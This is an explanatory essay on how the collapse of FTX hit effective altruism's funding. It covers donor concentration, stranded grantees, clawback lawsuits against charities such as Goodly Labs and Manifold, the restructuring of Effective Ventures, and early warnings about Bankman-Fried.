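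All these shares depend on who counts as a funder of effective altruism. The update *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first concluded that the movement's grantmaking had been falling since 2022, but withdrew this after readers supplied figures for donors and grants it had missed. One reader objected that many foundations outside the movement support the same charities and might provide most of their money. This seems plausible for global health and less likely for AI safety, which had few other funders in 2022, but outside funding would make any precise percentage unreliable in both fields.

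### The effective number of funders

Suppose that Open Philanthropy's donors held 50% of the money, FTX held 35%, and many small donors held the remaining 15%. The squared shares of the two large sources are 0.25 and 0.1225, and the small donors add almost nothing to the sum, so the effective number of sources is 1/0.3725, or about 2.7.

Without FTX, Open Philanthropy's donors would hold 50 of the remaining 65 parts, or 77%. Squaring that share gives 0.59, which corresponds to an effective number of funders of 1.7. Lindmark's dollar figures for longtermism alone give similar effective numbers, about 2.5 with FTX and 1.6 without.

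When FTX arrived, a movement that had depended overwhelmingly on one fortune gained a second large one, and its effective number of funders rose from about 1.7 to 2.7. By this measure it was better diversified in early 2022 than it had been for years. But the measure doesn't account for how risky each donor's fortune is. 80,000 Hours guessed in 2021 that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, and so carried most of the risk in the movement's combined portfolio. It advised individual donors to hold other kinds of assets. This was good advice, but small donors with 15% of the money could not have offset much of the risk in the other 85%.

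### Both large donors lost money in 2022

The figure of 2.7 also depends on the assumption that the two large donors were independent. They had no direct financial link. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that none of the funds it directed were invested in FTX or related companies. But both fortunes came from young technology businesses, and technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell together in 2022. At one point shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, were down more than 56% for the year, according to Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg's fortune sheds $71B as Meta Platforms' stock struggles*.

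Months before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy said that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021 because of the stock market. Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* later put them about a third below their level at the end of 2021. In a still later retrospective, Open Philanthropy wrote that they had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss.

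The fall also affected causes that FTX had barely funded. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health programmes. Open Philanthropy then cut this to $350 million. In its revised forecast, GiveWell (2022) also expected other donors to give less. In a separate document, GiveWell (2022) said their giving would depend partly on the prices of "certain tech stocks and cryptocurrencies". The smaller donors were therefore less independent than the calculation assumes.

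When the market fell, Open Philanthropy lost up to half of its available assets, while FTX's funding disappeared completely because customers' deposits were also missing. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that it had recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. Its giving grew more slowly than planned because of the market decline, but it was still able to fund grants. Having a second large donor therefore gave the movement some protection, though less than it would have had if the two donors had not depended on the same market.

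The effective number of independent donors depends on the correlation between the donors' failures, which nobody can estimate well from one bad year. For example, if the correlation had been 0.5 and each donor had been equally likely to fail, the 50/35/15 split would have been equivalent to about 1.8 independent donors instead of 2.7. That correlation would have removed most of the benefit of adding FTX even before FTX collapsed.

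Public estimates made Open Philanthropy's losses look worse than they were. A few days after the collapse, Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, down from the $25 billion Forbes had estimated in 2021. Karnofsky wrote that such reports substantially understated the available resources, partly because they left out money already in foundations, and that Meta shares were a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed. Moskovitz added on Twitter that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, and that Bloomberg's was close but missed about $3 billion in foundation assets. Adding that to Bloomberg's estimate of about $11.3 billion gives a total of about $14.3 billion.

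Correcting Moskovitz's wealth from $6.8 billion to $14.3 billion reduces the estimated fall in the movement's wealth from 70% to 54%. Both estimates start from the 2021 table, remove FTX and leave the smaller donors unchanged. The 54% estimate is probably too low, since many of the smaller donors had also lost money.

With Moskovitz's wealth at $14.3 billion, the effective number of funders after the collapse is about 2.2, higher than the earlier 1.7. It is higher only because the largest remaining donor had become poorer, which did not make grants easier to get.

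## How the loss reached projects and careers

The prospect of FTX's money changed career advice before the Future Fund had made any grants. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, estimated the movement's wealth and concluded that it had grown faster than the number of people who could put it to use, leaving a "funding overhang".

Todd illustrated this with numbers that he called "semi-made-up". He assumed that there were 7,500 effective altruists with $50 billion between them, and that their donors employed 30% of them at $100,000 each, or $225 million a year in total. If the donors could spend 2% of the $50 billion each year without running it down, they would have $1 billion a year, leaving an overhang of $775 million after salaries. The same calculation for 2015 gave an overhang of $125 million.

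### Planning for more money

If money was plentiful, another person who could spend it well was worth more than another donor. Todd wrote that he would typically prefer a suitable new founder, research leader or grantmaker to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. He encouraged people early in their careers to seriously consider other options before earning to give, and asked those already doing it to think about switching.

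Each switch reduced the movement's income and raised its costs. If a programmer stops donating $50,000 a year to take a $100,000 job at a charity, the movement needs another $150,000 a year. If a hundred people do the same, the large donors have to find another $15 million a year, and the movement loses a hundred small donors whose salaries didn't depend directly on FTX.

By the following spring, the expected sums were larger. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and called FTX's success the main reason to expect more money. He calculated that at a 5% return, the movement's donors could give about $2 billion a year without reducing their capital. At Todd's 2%, it would have been $800 million. MacAskill guessed that the Future Fund might grant $300 million in 2022, and he called for projects that could absorb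 much more money, even if they did somewhat less good per dollar. He also thought it had become more worthwhile to try things out and less so to study a small grant at length beforehand.

MacAskill wrote that total funding could fall a lot within five years, "especially if FTX crashes". But he argued that the movement should prepare above all for having more money, because it could do more good in that case. Building the capacity to spend would also keep its options open, since it could later decide not to use that capacity.

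That argument works less well for people than for an application system, which costs little to leave idle. Someone who has left a job to start an organisation needs a salary while the donors decide, and may not get the old job back if the donors say no.

Some people in the movement were already uneasy about the new money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay from December 2025, discusses several posts from spring 2022. One, from April, complained that people were boasting online of pretending to care about a cause to get a grant, and criticised an unconditional $50,000 scholarship for young people.

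It is unclear how many people changed careers because of the forecast. Todd thought the forecast had done little damage. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, written in July 2022 after technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen, Todd (2022) explained that he had dropped the term because it wrongly implied that there was a correct amount of money. He preferred to talk about the bar, the level of cost-effectiveness at which a project is worth funding. He roughly guessed that the bar for longtermist projects had dropped from 10 units in 2015 to 2, and had since risen to 3. He thought a twofold change would not affect many decisions, though a fivefold or tenfold change might.

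A reader objected that 80,000 Hours tended to popularise an idea and later warn that people had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed, but said he did not think anyone had taken the wrong career because of the overhang. He wrote this four months before FTX failed, so he could not have known who would lose a new job in the collapse.

In fairness, Todd's 2021 advice was cautious about individual careers. He estimated that the movement's main causes had perhaps 240 supporting jobs a year for about 1,000 people looking to start in them, and he said everyone should have a backup plan. He also recommended government and academic jobs, most of which do not depend on EA donors. A reader who followed all of this would have been fairly well protected, unlike one who remembered only that money was plentiful.

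### The first losses

A grantee's loss in November 2022 depended mostly on how much of the grant had already arrived and whether the grantee had other funders. The Future Fund had given $490,000 to a nine-week summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students. Those students had presumably finished before FTX fell, so they lost at most the chance of another grant. People who had planned around a promised grant and were still waiting for the money were much worse off.

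*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He was relying on a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund, which was meant to cover his tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not come by November, but he expected it in time for his first bill at the end of term. When he read about FTX's collapse, he did not at first realise it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

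Howcroft used the fund's announcements to identify at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and she put the total for university-linked projects at more than $13 million. One American recipient, judging by the numbers in online groups, told her that hundreds of students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. This seems high, because by June the fund had made only 119 grants below $50,000 in all areas, and presumably not all of those went to students. The guess could still be right if the fund made many more small grants over the summer, or if some students got FTX money through other organisations.

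Organisations with other income had an easier time, and two with far more money at stake than Kettnaker did not have to stop work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had not spent most of the money and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It set the $1.25 million aside for FTX's customers or creditors. ProPublica was still waiting for two-thirds of its $5 million, but promised to keep its pandemic reporting team going with other resources, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022).

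Effective Ventures, a pair of UK and US charities that legally housed several EA organisations, was in a weaker position. According to the EA Forum post *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, it was in a financial crisis because it had counted on receiving millions from FTX over the following years.

A participant in that discussion argued that the fraud was only part of the problem, because cryptocurrency prices would probably have collapsed anyway and even an honest FTX might have cut its giving by more than half. That seems right about the amount of money. But an honest donor with shrinking wealth can usually pay what it has already promised and give notice before it cuts the rest, while the Future Fund's grantees had no notice.

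The most alarming figure for FTX's AI funding overstates what AI safety lost. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item from December 2022, repeated a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. This almost certainly includes the $500 million investment in Anthropic. When an investor goes bankrupt, its shares normally pass to the bankrupt estate and the company keeps the cash. Without Anthropic, about $30 million remains, or roughly $430,000 for each of the other organisations, which is still a serious loss for a small research group.

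The loss also affected people and organizations outside effective altruism. Williams, in *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*, noted that natural scientists were among those left without promised money. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* pointed out that several of the Future Fund's larger recipients, especially bioscience firms, had no clear connection to the movement.

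### Applying to the remaining funders

Grantees who had lost FTX funding turned to the remaining funders, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. Within days of the run on FTX, it paused most new longtermist commitments, which covered work on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the EA community. It hoped to have a clearer plan in about a month. In the meantime, it honoured its existing commitments, kept considering urgent requests that seemed very likely to succeed, and offered core grantees money to avoid damaging disruptions. It expected to ask many other applicants to wait, but to fund them within three months.

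A delay that is short for a foundation can take up all the time a student has. A grant approved three months after the pause began would have come too late to keep Kettnaker at Cambridge that winter.

Open Philanthropy also said that it would raise its bar for funding. With FTX gone, it had more projects to choose from, so it would have to fund a smaller percentage of them, and some would get less than before. Its own assets had also fallen, while its spending and the longtermist community had been growing, so even without FTX's displaced grantees, some projects that it would have funded in 2021 would probably have missed out in 2023.

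Effective altruists disagreed about how far the funding bar should rise. Some urged Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so. They argued that an extra dollar should now do more good than usual, because the people and ideas were still there and the Future Fund's staff had already done much of the vetting. Letting good projects close, they added, might also discourage people from founding new ones. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove that a project was good. They said that if the weakest fifth of the Future Fund's projects were not worth supporting, it would be better to give the people on them three months' money to find something else than to fund those projects for years.

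These views are more similar than they seem. When the same projects compete for less money, the best unfunded project is better than before, and the bar for funding has to rise for the same reason. The main question was how much of its future money Open Philanthropy should spend in 2023. A donor that plans to spend billions over several decades can spread the effect of one bad year over all of them. But FTX's money was not coming back, so unless a new donor appeared, spending more in 2023 would leave less for every later year. People who expected another billionaire donor had good reason to want more spending immediately.

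Several teams in the movement set up emergency help for stranded grantees. One argument for doing so was that effective altruism needed to show people doing charity work that somebody would at least try to help them if a donor's money disappeared. Acting on that argument might mean supporting projects that would not normally have qualified, so donors who cared only about the best use of their money had reason to give elsewhere.

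Other funding was not always available in time, and some of it was also linked to cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship in AI safety offered five years of funding, but applications were due on 15 November, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fellowship was named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, kept the clearest record of the second round. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. It raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist projects. If its ratings had stayed consistent, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

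The fund then put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that passed the new bar, because it did not know how much money it would have. By a rough estimate, 72 of 100 typical grants from early 2022 would have passed the new bar, and only 43 would have been funded without a further wait. Bergal expected to make several of the delayed grants after the next round of fundraising.

This is contagion because many of the people affected would never have applied to FTX. But displaced grantees cannot explain all of the rise in applications. The largest increase, from 35 a month to 69, came in a year when FTX operated for more than ten months, and the later rise to 90 may also reflect growing interest in AI risk.

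The Long-Term Future Fund was also poorly placed to act as a backup. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of its money in 2022, Beaty and Gamboa counted it among the Future Fund's largest grantees, and it belonged to a project housed by Effective Ventures. It was too small as well, recommending $13 million in grants over 16 months, while the Future Fund had committed $20 million to AI alone in its first four months.

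Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, was unsure whether the movement should also pay people less. He had been setting grants for individual researchers at about 30% below what they could earn in industry. Lower pay would let the same money support more people and make it easier to keep projects going after a shock, but some good researchers would leave for better-paid work.

On paper, the movement still had a funding overhang. Subtracting the FTX founders' $16.5 billion from Todd's $50 billion leaves $33.5 billion, which provides $670 million a year at 2%, about three times the salary bill he calculated. With the later, lower estimate of Moskovitz's wealth, the total falls to about $21 billion, which still provides more than $400 million a year. People ran short of money anyway, which Todd's calculation didn't capture because it pooled all donors and causes. A fortune that its owners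 mean to spend over their lifetimes, partly on global health, doesn't help an AI safety researcher next month unless a grantmaker has time to assess the project and decides to fund it.

### How long the damage lasted

The shortage lasted well beyond the winter. In early July 2023, almost eight months after the bankruptcy, the Long-Term Future Fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending, and was hoping to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Grants from donors other than FTX for community building, research into priorities and similar support for the movement rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell 39% to $117 million in 2023. The 39% drop may overstate the change in what organisations had to spend, because Open Philanthropy sometimes records a multi-year grant entirely in its first year.

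80,000 Hours (2023) also revised its career advice after the collapse. It reported in May 2023 that it had moved founding a new project from its priority careers to a group it considered high-impact but especially competitive, partly because there was less funding and partly because people had already started so many projects. It added Bankman-Fried as a warning to its advice on earning to give and became more sceptical of the most ambitious versions of that path, though it did not rule them out.

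AI safety had better prospects of recovery than some other longtermist causes. Habryka thought in 2023 that the growing prominence of AI risk might ease the funding shortage, though it could also attract more people and increase competition for jobs. By December 2025, effective altruists were discussing what to do if employees of AI companies began to donate on a large scale, and at least some of those who had worried about a shortage about three years earlier were now worried about having too much money.

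Even strong growth in AI safety would not show that the people who lost grants in 2022 had recovered. Suppose a field has 300 researchers, 50 leave when a donor fails, and 150 newcomers join over the next three years, leaving it a third larger than before. The damage may have been small if the 50 were beginners, but if they were among the few people able to supervise beginners, the field could still have lost several years of progress on some problems.

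Some of the projects that ended may have been no great loss. The Future Fund approved regrants quickly and was deliberately experimenting, so some of the projects would have failed anyway. A first-person account, *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, describes a regrant for finding or training people to do research like the author's own. Such a project might have produced several good researchers or none, so it is hard to say how much its loss would matter.

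Successful projects are also easier to follow than those that stopped. The Future Fund had invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting platform, and the Long-Term Future Fund had given its founders $200,000. In June 2023 Linchuan Zhang, who had assessed the $200,000 grant, wrote that the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, although he was less sure that the grant had been the best use of the money now that funding was scarcer. Manifold was still running, so anyone could check how it was doing. A researcher who left AI safety for an ordinary software job would be much harder to find.

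Nobody seems to have tracked the Future Fund's grantees as a group, so it isn't known how many found other money within a few months, how many left their field for good, or how many would have run out of funding in 2023 anyway because their grants lasted one year. The fund's website, which announced many of the grants, is gone, though archived copies survive. There is also no list of the people who never applied anywhere after hearing that money was short.

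A survey could still answer some of these questions. The most useful comparison would be between grantees who had been paid by November 2022 and similar grantees who were still waiting, since the two groups often differed only in their payment dates. The comparison would be imperfect, because some grantees who had been paid were afraid to spend the money in case FTX's creditors wanted it back.

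## How bankruptcy law reached money already granted

Grantees could still lose money they had already received from FTX. When a US company goes bankrupt, its estate gathers the company's assets and divides them among the creditors. The estate can also recover some payments the company made before the bankruptcy, in what lawyers call a clawback. A charity may have to return the money even if it did nothing wrong and has already spent it.

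The rule is meant to protect creditors. If a company that can't repay its customers gives away $100 million, the customers have in effect paid for the gifts. Either the customers or the recipients have to bear the loss, and the law mostly puts it on recipients who gave nothing in exchange.

### Preferences and fraudulent transfers

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and usually recovers money from a creditor whom the company paid while leaving others unpaid. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), written by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel within days of the filing, warned that the estate would probably ask anyone who had received FTX money since about 11 August to return some or all of it. One reader had understood from other lawyers that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another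 reader pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter takes little effort to send even if the claim behind it is weak.

A fraudulent-transfer claim reaches back two years, which takes in every grant the Future Fund ever paid. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11* gives the estate two ways to make one:

- In actual fraud, the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
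- In constructive fraud, the company got less than reasonably equivalent value for the payment and was in financial trouble. Usually this means that it was already insolvent or that the payment made it so.

Only the company's intent matters, so the estate doesn't have to prove that the recipient knew of any fraud. FTX's solvency, which the criminal courts never had to decide, can also matter. A grantee that could show FTX was financially sound on the day of the grant would have a defense to a claim of constructive fraud, but not to a claim of actual fraud.

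The law protects a recipient who acted in good faith and gave value, but only up to the value given. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of an honest buyer who pays $300,000 for a house that turns out to be worth $1 million. If the seller goes bankrupt and a court undoes the sale, the buyer still has a claim on the house for $300,000.

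A charity has usually given its donor nothing of value to the donor's creditors. Even if a charity used its grant very well, FTX could not have sold a finished study of pandemics to repay its customers.

Congress exempted charitable gifts from claims of constructive fraud if they come to no more than 15% of the donor's gross annual income or, if larger, fit the donor's usual practice. But the exemption covers only gifts by an individual (a "natural person"), and the Future Fund's money came from companies through a foundation. It also doesn't protect gifts from claims of actual fraud.

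### A $500,000 grant, half of it spent

Suppose a charity received $500,000 from the Future Fund in March 2022 and had spent $250,000 of it on salaries by November. The estate can claim the full $500,000, because the claim depends on how much FTX paid out, not how much the charity has left. If the charity returns the unspent $250,000, it still owes another $250,000. It has to pay that from other income, and may have to close if it has none.

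The good-faith defence would help only if FTX had received something for its money. If the charity had also done $50,000 worth of research for FTX's business under the same agreement, it might keep $50,000 and owe $450,000. With an ordinary grant, it would owe the full $500,000.

In practice, both sides have reasons to settle. The charity avoids a long lawsuit, and the estate avoids spending its creditors' money to win a judgment against an organisation that can't pay. If the charity returned half the grant and spent another 15% of the grant on lawyers, it would need $325,000, which is $75,000 more than it had left. Spending the remaining $250,000 before settling would have been unwise, so the project might have stopped in November 2022 anyway.

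An individual grantee could be personally liable for the debt. If a grantee used the money to make smaller grants, the estate can sometimes pursue those recipients too.

### Who paid, and who went to court

The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures. Zach Robinson, who was then running its US charity, reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that the UK and US charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

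The UK charity regulator later reported a repayment of $4,246,503.16. Habryka, in *habryka's quick takes*, thought this seemed to contradict Robinson. But that sum is only the UK charity's share. Subtracting it from the total leaves $22,540,000, to the nearest dollar, for the US charity, so both figures can be correct.

Other organisations also chose to give everything back. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds* that it had returned all its FTX money under a settlement. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center set aside its $1.25 million to give back.

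Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, fought the FTX estate's claim and kept some of the money. The estate sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The estate wanted $5 million back. The Center for Applied Rationality argued that the money had never belonged to the estate, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says*.

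Lightcone later wrote that it had returned about half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. It therefore kept roughly 35%. In the same account, quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Lightcone's head says the defence took up most of his energy for a year. The 35% figure leaves out that time, which is a large loss for a small organisation.

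The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring new suits, and in November 2024, just before the deadline, it filed over thirty within a few days. White reports that several were against nonprofits and political action committees. Once the deadline passed, a recipient was probably safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend it. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a demand letter did not extend the deadline. By then, some grantees had waited two years to learn whether they could keep the money.

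One of the November suits led to the clearest ruling on grants. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI, had received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October. It asked the court to dismiss the case. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware mostly denied that request in the February 2026 *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*.

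Goodly's main argument, similar to the Center for Applied Rationality's, was that the estate had no claim to the grants because they came from the FTX Foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Owens found that the estate had alleged enough to treat the foundation and the companies as one. According to the complaint, the same insiders controlled both, the foundation's money came mainly from Alameda funds mixed with customer deposits, and each grant left the companies and reached Goodly on the same day.

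Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the fraud. Owens replied that charitable giving had improved the insiders' image, which helped hide the fraud and attract more investors. In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum had suggested, somewhat cynically, that grantees might argue they had given FTX value by improving its reputation. Under Owens's reasoning, that benefit counts against the grantee because it helps show why FTX made the grant.

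Owens did dismiss the estate's separate claim of unjust enrichment, which usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake, because the complaint did not suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or had done anything wrong. She gave the estate 30 days to ask to amend it. The fraudulent-transfer claims could go ahead even without any suggestion of wrongdoing by Goodly. Because a judge has to assume at this stage that the complaint is true, the estate would still have to prove its facts or settle.

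The October grant arrived 25 days before the bankruptcy, well within the period for preference claims, but the estate did not bring one. The lawyers who had doubted that preference law would apply to grantees seem to have been right, at least in this case. That didn't help Goodly, because the two-year rule covered the same money.

The estate sued Manifold Markets, the play-money forecasting platform, for $508,000 on 8 November 2024, as recorded in OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). In July 2025, after the deadline, the estate added Manifold for Charity, now called Manifund, to the suit and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000. The case was still unresolved in 2026, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*.

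The additional $1 million matches the Future Fund's investment in Manifold. If it is that investment, Manifold may have a better defence for this part than most grantees, since an investor gets a stake in the company for its money.

The estate has also lost a dispute over money bound for a charity. In January 2026 the bankruptcy court allowed Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, to direct $650,000 of bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. The estate appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). Rheingans-Yoo was claiming pay he said the company owed him, a very different position from that of a grantee defending a gift.

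### One legal entity for a dozen projects

Most of these claims affected a single organisation, but the one against Effective Ventures affected about a dozen projects because they were all legally part of the same two charities.

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella for two projects, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. By November 2022 it also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the grantmakers EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the magazine *Asterisk* and several others. Robinson, in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, puts their combined budget at over $100 million, so the settlement was about a quarter of a year's spending.

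A project housed within a charity can have its own name, staff and donors, but it can't own a bank account or be sued separately from the charity. If a project accepts money that a court later orders the charity to return, the charity owes the debt, and creditors can collect from all its assets except funds that the law protects for a particular purpose.

The sharing caused problems even before anyone made a claim. In 2022, some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent. Effective Ventures had no clear process for a project that ran out of funds, so these projects were in effect spending the charity's general money, which it had not committed to any of them. A separate organisation that spent promised money early would mainly have put its own finances at risk.

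Other projects' donors did not have to pay for the settlement. Robinson said that all the money for it came either from FTX or from donors who knew of this use and supported it. The projects could then raise funds again without new donors worrying that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors, an assurance nobody could give before the settlement.

Effective Ventures had also outgrown its management. Neither of its two charities had a chief executive, so their boards made the main decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the UK projects. The boards had begun discussing reforms before FTX fell but had not carried out most of them. They appointed interim chief executives over the following winter.

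### The regulator's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the UK charity on 19 December 2022. The inquiry covered the whole charity, including projects that had received no FTX money. In February 2023 the trustees reported a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee. The incident was unrelated to FTX, but the Commission examined it in the same inquiry.

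According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the UK charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when it reported the collapse. Its trustees separated this money from its other funds. They also obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, because anyone who handles money that may have come from a crime risks committing money laundering.

Two trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also held positions at the FTX Foundation. The other trustees excluded them from all decisions and discussions about the bankruptcy, and both resigned during the inquiry. Excluding them was the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but the board then had to deal with the crisis without the two members who knew the donor best.

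The inquiry ended on 22 May 2024, after 17 months. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed, and it found no evidence that they had mishandled a conflict of interest over FTX's grants. It was more critical of how the charity had worked before the collapse. Until October 2022, trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts when they joined the board, and it had sometimes been unclear whether the two trustees with FTX ties were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity also had financial policies that it did not follow or regularly review as its income grew.

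Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is accurate, but someone who read only the statement might not realise how weak the charity's controls were while it was taking FTX's money.

### Why the people involved said so little

Lawyers for Effective Ventures repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements, because the estate's lawyers might use them in a claim. In November and December 2022, staff and board members needed central approval to publish anything about FTX. MacAskill tried several times to post something, but the lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him. Effective Ventures relaxed the policy substantially in February 2023, but some staff stayed quiet because they were confused or afraid.

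The shared entity made the policy stricter than some projects would have chosen. The Centre for Effective Altruism had good reason to talk about FTX with a community that wanted answers, but another project might gain nothing from that conversation and still bear its share of any lawsuit. Having two charities in two countries made this harder, because staff had to work out whether sharing legal advice with the other charity might oblige them to disclose it in court.

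Robinson thinks the policy was too restrictive and seriously hurt the community's ability to understand what had happened. He is still unsure that adopting it was a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits or settlements. That uncertainty seems reasonable, because an organisation that stays silent and avoids a lawsuit usually can't tell whether the silence was the reason.

### Breaking up the charities, and the case for sharing

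In late 2023 the two boards decided to turn all the projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted this. Once they were separate, a claim against one would no longer endanger the others' money, and each could choose its own level of risk and have a board focused on that project.

Suppose that each of 12 projects has an independent 2% chance per year of accepting money that leads to a serious legal claim. Each project's yearly risk stays at 2% if the projects are legally separate, but rises to about 22% if they share one legal entity and any claim affects them all. To bring that back down to 2%, the shared entity's lawyers and accountants would have to cut the risk from each project's donors to about a twelfth of its original level.

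The example exaggerates what separation would have achieved in 2022, when the donors were not independent. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview were among the Future Fund's largest grantees, and the estate would probably have pursued both wherever they were housed. Separation would mainly have spared the projects that had taken little or no money from FTX.

Sharing an entity also has advantages, especially for new projects. A founder can start work without first registering a charity, finding trustees and setting up payroll, and a dozen projects can share the cost of staff that none could afford alone. Effective Ventures had charities in the UK and the US, so its projects could hire people and offer donors tax relief in both countries. Some project leaders told Robinson during the crisis that they were still glad to have joined, and outside organisations kept asking to join.

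Robinson believes that organisations that house smaller projects are still needed, but that starting a new one would be better than reforming Effective Ventures. Independent charities can also buy accounting and legal help from a common provider, which would still save them some of the cost without making them liable for one another's debts.

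## Why so many people trusted the same donor

Some of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues stopped trusting him four years before FTX collapsed. They had helped him build Alameda, which began as an effective altruist project. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half of Alameda's profits. Almost all the early employees came from the movement, and so did the first funders. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent Alameda $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

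### The departures from Alameda

By April 2018 Alameda's other managers wanted Bankman-Fried to leave. Four of them called him to a meeting and offered to buy him out, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023). He refused, and the four resigned along with about half of the company's 30 employees. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that they did not trust him to meet investors alone.

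Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to movement leaders. Four people who knew about the conversations told TIME that MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had heard warnings, and at least three people spoke to MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Bankman-Fried was then on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US charity. By the end of 2018 senior people were arguing by email about whether he should stay, and one of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* appeared soon after the collapse, but TIME's report four months later gave a much fuller account.

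Most of these warnings concerned Bankman-Fried's behavior as a boss. The people who left objected to his relationships with subordinates, his poor record-keeping and what they saw as a broken promise to share ownership of the company. The claim that he misled investors was closer to an accusation of fraud, but it concerned investors in Alameda. FTX did not yet exist in April 2018, so nobody who left then could have seen it misuse customers' deposits. Prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019, and none of the people who spoke to TIME claimed to have warned of a specific crime.

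Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda, recalled that Bankman-Fried kept all of the company's money in a single pool. This resembles FTX's later mixing of customers' deposits with Alameda's funds, but it is weaker evidence of that fraud than it looks. A commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) pointed out that a firm that trades its own capital normally has no need for separate pools.

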